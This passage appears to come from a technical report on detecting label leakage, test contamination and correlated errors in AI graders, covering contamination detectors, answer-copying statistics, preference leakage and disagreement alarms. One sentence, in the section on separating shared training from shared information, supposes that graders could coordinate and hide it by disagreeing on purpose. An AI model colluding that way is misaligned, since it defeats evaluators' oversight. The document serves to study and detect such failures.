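Suppose a share s of the labels are the grader's own earlier verdicts, and the grader repeats them. If it agrees with the remaining labels at rate a, its total agreement is s + (1 − s)a. The calibrated judge from the 200-answer example has an expected agreement of 87%. If half of the labels were its own earlier verdicts, its agreement would rise to 93.5%, and it would disagree with 13 labels instead of the 26 expected from its stated confidence.

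The surplus disappears if the confidence comes from repeated runs. Suppose nine runs in ten mark an answer as correct, which gives that verdict 90% confidence. If an earlier run of the same judge wrote the label, that run also had a 90% chance of marking the answer as correct. Verdicts at 90% confidence will therefore match the labels about 90% of the time, and the judge will look calibrated even if all its verdicts are wrong. Evaluators cannot detect this fault by counting errors, so they need a record of who or what wrote each label.

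#### Dropped disagreements

In the 200-answer example, a calibrated judge should have 26 disagreements. Suppose a script drops them all. The other 174 answers then show 100% agreement, but mean confidence rises only slightly, from 87% to 88%. It rises because the script drops a larger share of the low-confidence answers. The remaining confidences imply 20.8 expected errors, and the chance of seeing none is about one in 11 billion.

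Real filters are rarely so thorough. Evaluators can check a filter's influence by rescoring the items with every dropped item counted as an error. If there are still too few errors, the filter cannot fully explain the shortage.

#### The best of several runs

Evaluators may try several prompts or settings and publish the one with the highest agreement. Part of its lead over the others is luck on these particular items, which does not raise the stated confidence. If a calibrated judge states 90% confidence on each of 100 answers, the standard deviation of agreement is three percentage points. The best of ten independent runs will then average 94.6% agreement, about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean.

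A run with three errors or fewer has a p-value below 0.01. The chance of this is 0.8% for one run and 7.5% for the best of ten independent runs. In practice the increase is smaller, because runs on the same items tend to make the same errors. A Bonferroni correction accounts for picking the best of several runs, but only if the evaluators disclose how many they tried.

### A leak in script classification

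Items can carry information about one another's labels without being copies. In *Evaluation protocols for historical script classification*, Naryzhnyi, Popkov and Bakalin (2026) trained an image classifier to recognize 14 types of script in 715 pages from 171 medieval Hebrew manuscripts. The classifier gives probabilities for small square patches of a page, and the researchers average these to get probabilities for the whole page.

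The classifier was evaluated on two splits of the data. The first split the data by page, which put other pages of almost every test manuscript in the training data. The second kept all the pages of a manuscript together, so the classifier had never seen the test manuscripts. Every page was a test page exactly once under each split.

The classifier named the right script on 97% of pages when the data was split by page, but on only 54% when it was split by manuscript. Some of the difference came from recognizing the manuscript instead of the script. On patches that contained no writing, the classifier gave the right answer 73% of the time if it had trained on other pages of the manuscript, and 25% of the time if it had not. The researchers then reduced each patch to two values, ink and background. This removed many cues from the writing surface, but accuracy still differed by 39 percentage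 points between the two splits.

| Page-level evaluation | Mean confidence | Share right | Agreement surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale, familiar manuscripts (leak) | 0.92 | 0.97 | +0.05 |
| Greyscale, unseen manuscripts | 0.70 | 0.54 | −0.16 |
| Two values, familiar manuscripts (leak) | 0.826 | 0.975 | +0.149 |
| Two values, unseen manuscripts | 0.609 | 0.582 | −0.027 |
| Greyscale, unseen manuscripts, after temperature scaling | 0.436 | 0.541 | +0.105 |

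Counting errors would have flagged the leaky greyscale evaluation. The classifier's mean confidence of 0.92 implies about 57 errors on 715 pages, but it made 20, which is five standard deviations too few if errors are independent. Pages from the same manuscript probably tend to be right or wrong together. But there are only about four pages per manuscript, so even if they were always right or wrong together, the standard deviation would only roughly double, and the error count would still be about 2.5 standard deviations below expectation.

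The same count would also have raised a false alarm. To correct the overconfidence on unseen manuscripts, Naryzhnyi and colleagues applied temperature scaling, fitted on patches from other unseen manuscripts. This made the page confidences too low, implying about 403 errors when the classifier made 328. That surplus was larger than the one in the leaky greyscale evaluation, even though this evaluation had no leak.

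Counting errors at the patch level would not have revealed the leak. The split by page raised accuracy on patches from 43% to 90%, but confidence was even higher. In the top confidence band, which held 87% of the patches, mean confidence was 0.997 and accuracy was 0.957. Those confidences implied about 80 errors, but the classifier made about 1,200. It therefore looked slightly overconfident, whereas the test checks for underconfidence.

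Averaging makes the sign differ between patches and pages. A few wrong patches lower a page's mean confidence, but the classifier still labels the page correctly as long as the right script has the highest average. The classifier can therefore be overconfident about patches and underconfident about pages.

Expected calibration error would have been misleading too. For patches, it was 0.065 with the leak and 0.444 without, so the leak made the classifier look well calibrated. But with two-valued images, the page-level error was larger with the leak.

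Comparing against a clean set works much better. The surplus was 0.218 higher with the leak than without it on greyscale pages (95% interval 0.147 to 0.289), and 0.177 higher on binary images. Both comparisons use the same pages, so differences in page difficulty cannot explain the change. However, splitting by manuscript also leaves fewer manuscripts to train on, and Naryzhnyi and colleagues could not separate this effect from that of the leak.

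### How much different leaks inflate scores

Two benchmarks measured the effects of several types of leak by running the same classifier with and without each one. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, used 2,047 tabular datasets. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, used eight datasets and 600 paired runs. Both measured the change in AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive item above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

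| Leak | Change in AUC, 2,047 datasets | Change in AUC, 8 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the inputs using test items | 0.000 | −0.0001 |
| Filling in missing values using test items | Not reported | −0.001 |
| Using test results to decide when to stop training | +0.008 | Not reported |
| Copying 20% of the test items into the training data | Not reported | +0.015 |
| Choosing input features using test labels | +0.018 with many features | +0.019 |
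| Replacing categories with their average label, including test labels | +0.021 | +0.024 |
| Choosing the best of ten configurations on the test set | +0.040 | Not reported |
| Choosing the best of ten random seeds on the test set | +0.045 | Not reported |

Leaks that didn't involve labels had almost no effect on the score, while leaks through test labels or copied items consistently raised it. The figure for random seeds is the least certain. In a separate experiment by Roth, choosing the best of ten seeds added 0.016 for random forests and nothing for logistic regression, which gives the same result with every seed. The gain also shrank to 0.005 on datasets of 10,000 rows, as expected if it comes from luck. Choosing among configurations still added 0.039 at that size, because some configurations really are better.

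Copied items helped most when the model could memorize them. In Sharma's benchmark, they added 0.026 for random forests but only 0.007 for logistic regression. Roth found the same pattern across six algorithms, with the largest standardized effect for unrestricted decision trees, which can fit every training item exactly. Neither benchmark included language models, which can also memorize text.

Label leaks and copied items raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.2 percentage points in Sharma's runs. Leaks of this size are hard to detect by counting errors. Suppose a calibrated grader gives 500 verdicts at 90% confidence, and a leak raises its agreement from 90% to 92%. Even if its confidence stays the same, a test on the error count gives a p-value below 0.01 only about 18% of the time.

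Confidence may change, because all of these leaks reach the classifier before it gives its verdict. Sharma also measured log loss, which falls when a classifier gives higher probabilities to the right labels. It fell by 0.055 to 0.087 under the three harmful leaks. This is consistent with confidence and accuracy both rising, but log loss doesn't measure which rose more.

The medieval manuscripts produced a much larger effect than any of these leaks. Both benchmarks mostly split their data at random, which can put related items on both sides of the split. The effect of these related items depends on the dataset, so a general figure from tabular data can't replace a check on the benchmark itself.

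### Comparing original and reworded questions

High confidence alone doesn't show whether a model has real ability or has benefited from a leak. Several methods measure how confidence changes when the wording or context changes. They have been tested on language models that answer questions or continue text, but evaluators could also apply them to the items a judge grades.

An early example is PaCoST, which Zhang, Lin and Wan (2024), in *PaCoST*, designed to detect whether a model had trained on a benchmark. It assumes that a model is more confident on the exact wording it trained on than on a paraphrase. The method works as follows:

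1. Another language model rewords each question without changing its meaning.
2. The tested model answers both versions.
3. The tested model then has to say whether each of its answers is correct. The probability it gives to "Yes" is its confidence.
4. For each question, subtract the confidence on the reworded version from the confidence on the original.
5. A paired t-test checks whether the average difference is above zero. The test statistic is the average difference divided by its standard error, s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of questions.

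The benchmark counts as contaminated if the p-value is below 0.05. Each question serves as its own control, so the test doesn't flag a benchmark just because its questions are easy.

To test the method, Zhang and colleagues trained two small models on the answers to 1,000 questions published after the models' release. The p-values were 0.00000006 for Llama-2 and 0.0002 for Mistral. The method also detected the training with only 100 of the questions. Six comparisons without contamination all gave p-values above 0.1, but that is too few to establish the false-alarm rate.

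They then tested ten open models on six popular benchmarks. The p-value was below 0.05 for 24 of the 60 model-benchmark pairs, whereas chance alone would produce about three. Nobody knows which of these models had trained on the benchmarks, so we can't tell from this result how often the method was right.

*MMBench-Live* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) later found a likely false alarm. The paper introduced 5,900 new questions about recent images to replace an older benchmark, and applied PaCoST to one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on both sets.

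| Benchmark | Average drop in confidence after rewording | Standardized effect | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 0.0118 | 0.097 | 0.0000000001 |
| New questions | 0.0060 | 0.059 | 0.000003 |

Under the usual rule, both benchmarks count as contaminated, although the model can hardly have memorized newly generated questions. Rewording may make a question slightly less clear, and with thousands of questions, even a drop of 0.6 percentage points is statistically significant. The researchers therefore treat the result as a relative signal rather than a diagnosis of contamination.

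The new questions can serve as a clean comparison set. The drop was 0.0058 larger on the original questions than on the new ones. The reported effect sizes imply a standard error of about 0.0023 for this difference, which gives a z of about 2.5 and a one-sided p-value of about 0.005. This is still evidence that the model had seen the original benchmark, but it is much weaker than a p-value of one in ten billion would be.

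PaCoST needs the model's output probabilities, and it can test whole benchmarks but not single questions. It would probably miss a leak if the training data contained many paraphrases of each question, or if the model gave nearly 100% confidence to both versions of a question.

### Comparing confidence with and without an added example

CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context), from *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025), measures how well a model predicts the text of the items themselves. It builds on the observation that an example from an unfamiliar dataset helps a model predict the next item, because the example reveals the style and format. A model that trained on the dataset has already learned these, so the example gives it no new information and can disrupt its recall of the memorized text.

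For each item, CoDeC measures the average log-probability that the model assigns to the item's actual tokens. It then places another item from the same dataset before it and measures the average again. The contamination score is the percentage of items whose average falls, meaning that the added item made them harder to predict. CoDeC's thresholds classify scores above 80% as a warning, those below 60% as no evidence of contamination, and those in between as ambiguous.

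The method was tested on models whose training data are public, using datasets that were in the training data and others released later. The score separated the two kinds of dataset with an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 89.6% for the best of three older methods. Training four models on chosen datasets raised the score above 90% each time. About 100 items were enough for a stable score.

They also report several cases in which the score is misleading:

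- GPT-OSS 20B scored above 99% on every dataset. It is so strongly tuned for chat and reasoning that added text makes it worse at predicting ordinary text.
- Unseen datasets with very varied items can score up to 60%, because one item says little about the next.
- A dataset of nearly identical items gets a low score even if the model trained on it, because each item makes the next one easy to predict.
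- Labels such as "Question:" that were not in the training text lower the score.

A high CoDeC score can also result from training on similar texts, so it does not prove that the model trained on the benchmark itself. The developers recommend comparing several models on each dataset, including one that cannot have trained on it. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) used CoDeC to check its own benchmark datasets.

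The developers advise running the calculation only on text that would certainly have appeared in training, such as the question. A high score would then suggest that the grader had been trained on the exam questions, but it would not show that the human markers' labels were also in the training data.

### Measuring how predictable the question is

*LogProber* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) introduces a method that also examines how confidently a model predicts the wording of the question. A capable model may be sure of an answer it has worked out, but it should rarely be able to predict the exact wording of a question it has never seen. The paper's example is a repeating sequence of the digits 1, 7 and 8, which most models can continue with near certainty without having seen the question before.

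LogProber adds up the negative log-probability that the model assigns to each token of the question. If the model has learned the text, later tokens add almost nothing, so the running total levels off early. The method condenses the shape of this curve into a single score, and a score below 1 indicates contamination.

The first tests used seven well-known puzzles and seven new versions of them. For the original Llama model, the average score was −0.40 on the old puzzles and 2.64 on the new ones. The researchers then trained the model on the new puzzles in different ways:

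| Training text | Does accuracy rise? | Does LogProber detect contamination? |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | Yes | Yes |
| Answer only, with the question as input | Yes | No |
| Question only | No | Yes |

Developers often fine-tune models to produce the right output for a given input without training them to predict the input. This answer-only training is a serious problem for anyone testing a grader, because a judge that learned the benchmark's labels this way would agree with the key more often, and LogProber, a method for detecting leaks, would miss it. LogProber makes the opposite mistake with question-only training, where it flags a leak that doesn't improve accuracy.

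In a larger test on general-knowledge and coding questions, LogProber detected contamination with more than 98% accuracy. Yax and colleagues compared it with CDD, an older method that checks whether a model's answers hardly vary when it is asked the same question repeatedly. CDD flagged the general-knowledge questions as contaminated even for a model that had not been trained on them in the experiment, probably just because the model was confident. The contamination in this test was heavy, though, with 100 copies of each leaked general-knowledge question in the training data.

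### Items seen only a few times

The number of times a leaked test item appears in training makes a large difference to how well it can be detected. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, used pairs of language models trained identically, except that one model in each pair also received test items. Some items appeared once and others up to 256 times. They checked how well four simple scores, all based on the probability of the text, could distinguish these items from test items that neither model had received.

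| Copies in the training data | AUC across three benchmarks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52–0.56 |
| 16 | 0.66–0.79 |
| 64 or 256 | 0.98–1.00 |

For items seen once, the scores were barely better than guessing. CoDeC and PaCoST combine evidence from a whole benchmark, so they might detect weaker contamination, but this experiment did not include them.

Wei and colleagues propose that developers deliberately add some test items to the training data and record how often each appears. Evaluators can use these known items to convert a memorization score into a probability that the model saw an item, then give less weight to items it probably saw. Ten known items were enough for the simplest methods. If the leaked items were harder than the rest, giving them less weight leaves an easier test, and the corrected score is still too high. The researchers therefore also estimate how the model would have done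 on those items without the leak.

Comparing scores between models can be misleading too. *MemGuard-Alpha* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether scores of this kind could show which of seven language models had trained on financial data from a given date. The raw scores seemed to work very well, with AUCs of up to 0.99, but the models' scores were on different scales. Correcting for this reduced the AUC to between 0.487 and 0.537, which is about chance. The raw scores had mostly reflected which model produced them. For the same reason, an evaluator cannot conclude that a judge saw the labels just because it is more confident than another judge.

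### The missing test of the agreement surplus

No published study appears to have measured how often an agreement surplus detects planted leakage. The manuscript evidence comes closest because it includes agreement and confidence with and without a known leak, but it covers only one dataset and one type of leak. The work on planted test items covers many levels of exposure but evaluates memorization scores rather than the surplus.

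Such a study could use the paired models from Wei and colleagues. Researchers could record both models' answers and confidences on the same items and calculate the surplus separately for each number of copies. The model without test items would provide the normal surplus. Repeating this on many samples of items would show how often the test detects a leak at each number of copies and how often it raises a false alarm.

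Leaks that occur after the verdict would take less compute to study, because they require no training. Researchers could take the saved files of a sound evaluation, replace some labels with the grader's verdicts or drop a known share of the disagreements, and then count how often the p-value falls below the threshold.

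## Agreement between graders that share training or information

Graders with similar training may make the same mistakes, and one grader may have access to another's verdicts. Either can lead graders to agree on wrong verdicts, yet evaluators often run several graders on the same items and treat agreement as a sign that the verdicts are right. To recognize unusually high agreement, evaluators need to know how often graders would agree if each judged the items separately.

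### How often two graders should agree

Two graders that each return one of two verdicts agree when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, their expected agreement is 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745.

This calculation treats all items as equally difficult. Suppose instead that both graders are always right on half of the items and have a 70% chance of being right on the other half. Each is still right 85% of the time overall. They agree on all the easy items and on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the hard ones, so the expected agreement is 0.79, even though their errors are related only through the difficulty of the items.

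The difference matters when an evaluator has to judge an observed result. Suppose the graders agree on 165 of 200 items.

| Baseline | Expected matches | Standard deviation | p-value for 165 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 149 | 6.2 | 0.005 |
| Item-level accuracy | 158 | 4.9 | 0.09 |

The graders' agreement suggests a shared cause when compared with the baseline from overall accuracy, but is only weak evidence of one when compared with the item-level baseline. Calibrated confidences can provide each grader's chance of being right on an item. If these chances are q₁ and q₂, the graders match with probability q₁q₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂). Adding these probabilities across items gives the expected number of matches.

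Miscalibrated confidences distort this comparison, as they do the error count. Two graders that state 85% on every item but are right 97% of the time will agree on about 94% of items, far above the 74.5% that their confidences imply. The item-level baseline also loses its advantage if confidence hardly changes with difficulty, which Wang and colleagues found in small reasoning models.

### Tests for copied exam answers

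Examiners face a similar problem when two students hand in suspiciously alike answers. An answer-copying index measures whether the students gave more identical answers than honest work would produce. *A derivation of the optimal answer-copying index and some applications* (Romero, Riascos and Jara, 2018) gives each question its own match probability. If the students worked honestly and the matches are independent, the number of matches follows a Poisson-binomial distribution, as the error count does. If one student copied the answers to some questions, the match probability on those questions becomes 1.

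Romero and colleagues find the best test using the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 theorem about choosing between two fully specified hypotheses. Here the hypotheses are that a student copied nothing and that the student copied a particular set of questions. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed number of matches if the student copied those questions, divided by its probability if the student copied nothing. By the lemma, a test that flags the student when this ratio is high detects copying at least as often as any other test with the same false-alarm rate.

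Romero and colleagues prove that the ratio rises with the number of matches, whichever questions the student copied. Counting the matches and raising an alarm above a cut-off is therefore the best test for every set of copied questions.

The proof assumes that the match probabilities are known, but examiners have to estimate them. An unconditional index treats both students' answers as uncertain. For each option, it multiplies the probabilities that the two students choose it, then adds up the products. A conditional index takes one student's answers as fixed and uses the probability that the other student would choose the same options. In simulations based on 12 national exams in Colombia, a conditional index that estimated each option's probability from the student's ability did best among the indices that kept to the intended false-alarm rate.

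For automated graders, a conditional index is appropriate when one grader is suspected of copying another's verdicts, and an unconditional index when two graders may have drawn on a common source. Comparing every pair among nine graders takes 36 tests, so a Bonferroni correction would lower a significance threshold of 0.01 to about 0.0003 for each pair.

### Why shared wrong answers are stronger evidence

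A shared wrong answer is much stronger evidence of copying than a shared right answer, but a simple count of matches gives both the same weight. Suppose a student has an 85% chance of choosing the right answer to a question and a 5% chance of choosing each of three wrong ones. If the neighbour's answer is right, an honest student matches it with probability 0.85 and a copier with probability 1, so a match favours copying by a factor of only 1.18. If the neighbour's answer is wrong, an honest student matches it with probability 0.05, so the factor is 1/0.05 = 20. It takes about 18 shared right answers to provide as much evidence as one shared wrong answer.

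This does not contradict the proof by Romero and colleagues, which covers tests based on the total number of matches. A test that uses the individual answers can give more weight to surprising ones. *Catching Cheating Students* also found, in data from a university science course, that matching wrong answers indicated cheating more strongly than matching right ones.

Copying between graders, like copying between exam candidates, is especially hard to detect when both are usually right. Richmond and Roehner (2015), in *The detection of cheating in multiple choice examinations*, simulated exams in which one pair of candidates cheated, and counted the right answers that each pair shared. When candidates were right 90% of the time, the cheating pair hardly stood out, even with 200 questions.

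Matching wrong verdicts on a two-way scale are also weaker evidence of copying than matching wrong answers to a multiple-choice question, because two graders that are both wrong have to agree. If each grader is right 85% of the time, a shared wrong verdict favours copying over independent grading by a factor of 1/0.15 = 6.7. Scores on a longer scale, or the reasons a grader gives for rejecting an answer, leave more ways to be wrong, so matching errors in them are stronger evidence.

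The same reasoning applies to a grader and its answer key. Suppose an audit finds five wrong labels in the key, and the grader matches all five. If the grader normally has an 85% chance of being right on such items, the probability that it would get all five wrong is 0.15^5, or about one in 13,000. The grader may have seen the labels, but misleading items could also lead it and a human marker to make the same mistakes independently.

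Van der Linden and Sotaridona, in *A statistical test for detecting answer copying on multiple-choice tests*, assume that students reach their answers by knowing, guessing or copying. Language models can also give the same wrong answer without guessing or copying, because they can learn the same misconception from similar training data.

### Adjusting for chance with output probabilities

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure of model similarity called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). It uses the probabilities two models give each answer option, so it distinguishes a near tie from a confident answer and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

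observed agreement = average over questions of the sum of p₁(o) × p₂(o) over all options o

chance agreement = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × average of 1/(number of options − 1)

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities the two models give to option o, and p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities they give to the correct option. CAPA is 0 if the models agree as often as independent models would, and positive if they agree more often.

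CAPA can be positive only because the same questions are hard for both models, since its chance baseline depends on average probabilities. Suppose two models each give the correct answer a probability of 1 on half of a set of yes-or-no questions and 0.7 on the other half. Their chance agreement is 0.745. If they are certain on the same half, their observed agreement is 0.79 and CAPA is 0.045/0.255, or about 0.18. If they are certain on opposite halves, observed agreement is 0.70 and CAPA is about −0.18.

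Goel and colleagues studied nine judges that marked free-text answers without a reference answer. The answers came from 39 models and covered 8,707 questions. The researchers used CAPA to measure how similar each model was to each judge on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Judges passed more answers from models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. After the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65.

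In one example, Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Qwen2.5-7B was right less often on the multiple-choice questions (41% of the time, compared with 51% for Llama-3.1-70B).

They also divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity was higher among more accurate models. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty explains little of the trend.

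### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, the average was 60%. Random choice among three wrong options would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

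Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of all questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models.

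Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If two models are both wrong and independently choose among three wrong options with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, they will match 54% of the time. Tempting options could therefore explain many of the matches on Helm, but they would not explain a pair that matches 99.87% of the time.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether difficulty explains shared errors. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli scored them against the majority view of 100 people on each of 1,000 items. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. Kohli then measured each item's difficulty by how much the people disagreed, and shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty. This kept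 each judge's error rates the same, but the average correlation fell to 0.060, so difficulty measured this way explained only a small part of the correlation.

The design effect, which corrects for correlated items, also applies to correlated judges. A panel of nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 provides as much information as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for its best single judge.

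Shared errors also make a panel's vote a poor source of confidence. All nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 items. If their errors were independent, 99.99% of these verdicts should be right, with about 0.03 errors expected. Only 90.9% were right, leaving 29 errors. An evaluator who used 99.99% as the panel's confidence would make the panel overconfident and would miss a leak that removed most of those errors.

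*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports, from an exploratory check, that confident errors recur across providers more often than the models' separate error rates would predict.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. It also works for graders with error rates e₁ and e₂ and a correlation ρ between their errors:

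probability that both are wrong = e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

If two graders are each wrong 15% of the time, a correlation of 0.3 between their errors raises the probability that both are wrong from 2.3% to 6.1%. Their rate of agreement rises from 74.5% to 82%, but the share of agreed verdicts that are wrong also rises, from 3.0% to 7.4%.

Choosing graders from different model families reduces their shared errors only a little. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of 15 open models to detect whether each model treated a claim as true. With one type of classifier, the correlation between errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share was 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them. The models' individual error rates accounted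 for about half of the shared errors, and choosing a different family does not reduce those rates.

### Judges that agree with one another but not with people

High agreement among judges may reflect the quality of the responses or a shared blind spot. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 42 judges, 27 of which were adapted versions of other models. In the clearest comparison, five judges and three human raters scored 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The table gives the average correlations between pairs of scorers.

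| Rubric | Judge and judge | Human and human | Judge and human | Judge-human relative to human-human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 66% |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 88% |

The researchers treat linguistic acceptability and hallucinations as subjective. On both, the judges agreed with each other about as much as people agreed with each other, but they agreed much less with people. The gap was smaller for task quality, which scorers can check against stated requirements.

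The comparison has to use individual raters on both sides. Comparing judges with the average of three raters raised the correlation for task quality from 0.418 to 0.519, above the human figure of 0.474. An average is less noisy than one person's scores, so using one makes judges look better than they are.

Adding more judges didn't close the gap with a human rater on the subjective rubrics. For linguistic acceptability, one judge had a correlation of about 0.25 with the average of two human raters. The researchers projected that an unlimited panel of similar judges would reach about 0.40, while a third human rater reached about 0.43. On task quality, two judges were enough to match the human rater.

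On a second benchmark, of health advice, 14 judges also agreed far more with one another than with people about which of two answers was better. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement adjusted for chance, was 0.445 between judges and 0.128 between judges and people. The most similar judges often came from different companies, so the judges on a panel could make the same mistakes even if different companies supplied them.

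### Preference leakage

The way a model was trained can also bias the judge that grades it. Many developers train a new model, called a student, on responses written by a stronger one. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is named for the inflated scores that a student gets when the judge is related to the model that wrote the student's training data.

In the preference leakage experiments, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each wrote responses to the same 30,000 prompts, and a separate copy of a small model (a "student") was trained on each set. The three large models then judged contests between the students. The preference leakage score covers two students at a time, with the large models whose responses they were trained on as the judges. For each student, take the win rate given by its related judge, subtract the average of the two judges' win rates for that student, and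 divide by that average. If the related judge gives a student a 60% win rate and the other judge gives it 40%, the average is 50% and the result is 10/50, or 20%. The score is the average of the two students' results.

| Relationship between judge and data-writing model | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The data-writing model learned from the judge, on the same prompts | 19.3% |
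| The data-writing model learned from the judge, on different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

These figures come from the comparison between GPT-4o's and Gemini's students, with Mistral-7B as the small model. With GPT-4o and Llama, the score was close to zero, so the effect is not universal.

The judges couldn't reliably recognize their own students' responses, but a small classifier trained for the task correctly identified which of the three students had written a response 82.4% of the time. The responses therefore did contain distinctive features, and style appears to be one of them. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the responses to remove their style reduced the score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%.

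In these contests, preference leakage made GPT-4o and Gemini disagree, because each favoured its own student. A panel of judges from one family could instead unanimously favour the same student. If a related model had also written the answer key, the panel would agree with the key for the same reason. Evaluators can check for this by adding a judge from an unrelated family and comparing the win rates that the judges give each student.

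### Alarms based on disagreement

Disagreement can prove that a grader has made errors even without an answer key. If two graders give different verdicts on a yes-or-no item, one of them must be wrong. If they disagree on 40 of 100 items, they made 40 errors between them on those items, so at least one grader made 20 or more. If both were supposed to be right more than 80% of the time, at least one has failed.

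*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this kind of reasoning to build an alarm. The user sets a minimum accuracy for each label. Because the answer key is unknown, the method tries every possible combination of label counts in the key and checks whether all the judges could have reached the minimum, given how often each judge used each label. If no combination allows this, at least one judge is below the minimum. The alarm cannot identify which one, and it assumes that every item has a right answer.

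The worked example has 25 comparisons of two responses, A and B. One grader chose A five times, B ten times and a tie ten times. The other chose A four times, B 18 times and a tie three times. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, states that any minimum above 46% would trigger the alarm, but this figure is too low. Suppose the key contained six As, 15 Bs and four ties:

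| | As right | Bs right | Ties right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grader | 5 of 6 | 10 of 15 | 4 of 4 |
| Second grader | 4 of 6 | 15 of 15 | 3 of 4 |

Both graders would then be right on at least two thirds of the items with each label. If the minimum were any higher, the key could contain at most five As, 14 Bs and four ties, a total of only 23 items. These counts therefore justify an alarm only if the minimum is above two thirds.

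If the judges agree on every item, they would all score perfectly against an answer key that matched their verdicts. No minimum accuracy can then trigger the alarm, even if the judges are wrong half the time and copy one another. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a case in which ten AI reviewers unanimously but wrongly confirmed a security flaw in the OpenSSL software library. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist.

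Gorbett and colleagues can detect some shared errors without labels, even when the models agree. They give each model two claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is below 72" and "61 is above 72". If two models each accept both claims, they must have made the same error. The share of claim pairs on which this happens is a lower limit on how often both models accept a false claim.

In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, two models both accept the false claim in ten of 100 pairs. In six of those ten, they also accept the true claim, so the method detects the error. In the other four, they reject the true claim, and the method misses the error. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no analysis of unlabelled verdicts can distinguish such shared errors from agreement on the truth without further assumptions, because exchanging the labels "true" and "false" leaves the verdicts unchanged.

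Evaluators could use the same method on judges that compare responses by asking each judge whether A is better than B and, separately, whether B is better than A. If two judges each answer yes to both questions, they share an error, because at most one of those answers can be correct.

### Separating shared training from shared information

Graders with similar training may have learned the same habits and misconceptions. Graders may also have access to the same information about particular items, such as leaked labels or another grader's verdicts. Either can raise agreement above the item-level baseline. Deliberate coordination could do so too, and graders could conceal it by disagreeing on some items on purpose.

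Comparing agreement under different conditions can separate some of these causes, which a single agreement figure cannot do. In the table, isolated graders run separately, and their prompts contain no reference labels or verdicts from other graders. The table's predictions follow from how each cause works and assume an accurate baseline.

| Cause | Benchmark, usual pipeline | Benchmark, isolated graders | New items, isolated graders |
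|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty alone | At the baseline | At the baseline | At the baseline |
| Similar training | Above | Above | Above |
| Both graders trained on the benchmark's labels | Above | Above | At the baseline |
| One grader sees the other's verdicts | Above | At the baseline | At the baseline |

Exams provide some evidence that isolation reduces copying. In *Catching Cheating Students*, suspicious matches almost disappeared when the university assigned seats at random and increased monitoring. Studying together could not explain the original matches. The university made both changes at once, so their separate effects are unknown.

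Real graders usually have similar training, whether or not they also share information, so their agreement will probably be above the baseline on new items too. Evaluators should therefore look for a change in agreement between conditions. Suppose two graders agree on 85% of benchmark items and 79% of equally difficult new items. With 200 items in each set, the standard error of the difference is 3.8 percentage points, so z is 1.6. With the same agreement rates, about 440 items in each set would lower the one-sided p-value to 0.01. Running the same benchmark items with and without isolation usually requires fewer items, because each item serves as its own control.

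## Wrong answer keys and faulty scoring code in real benchmarks

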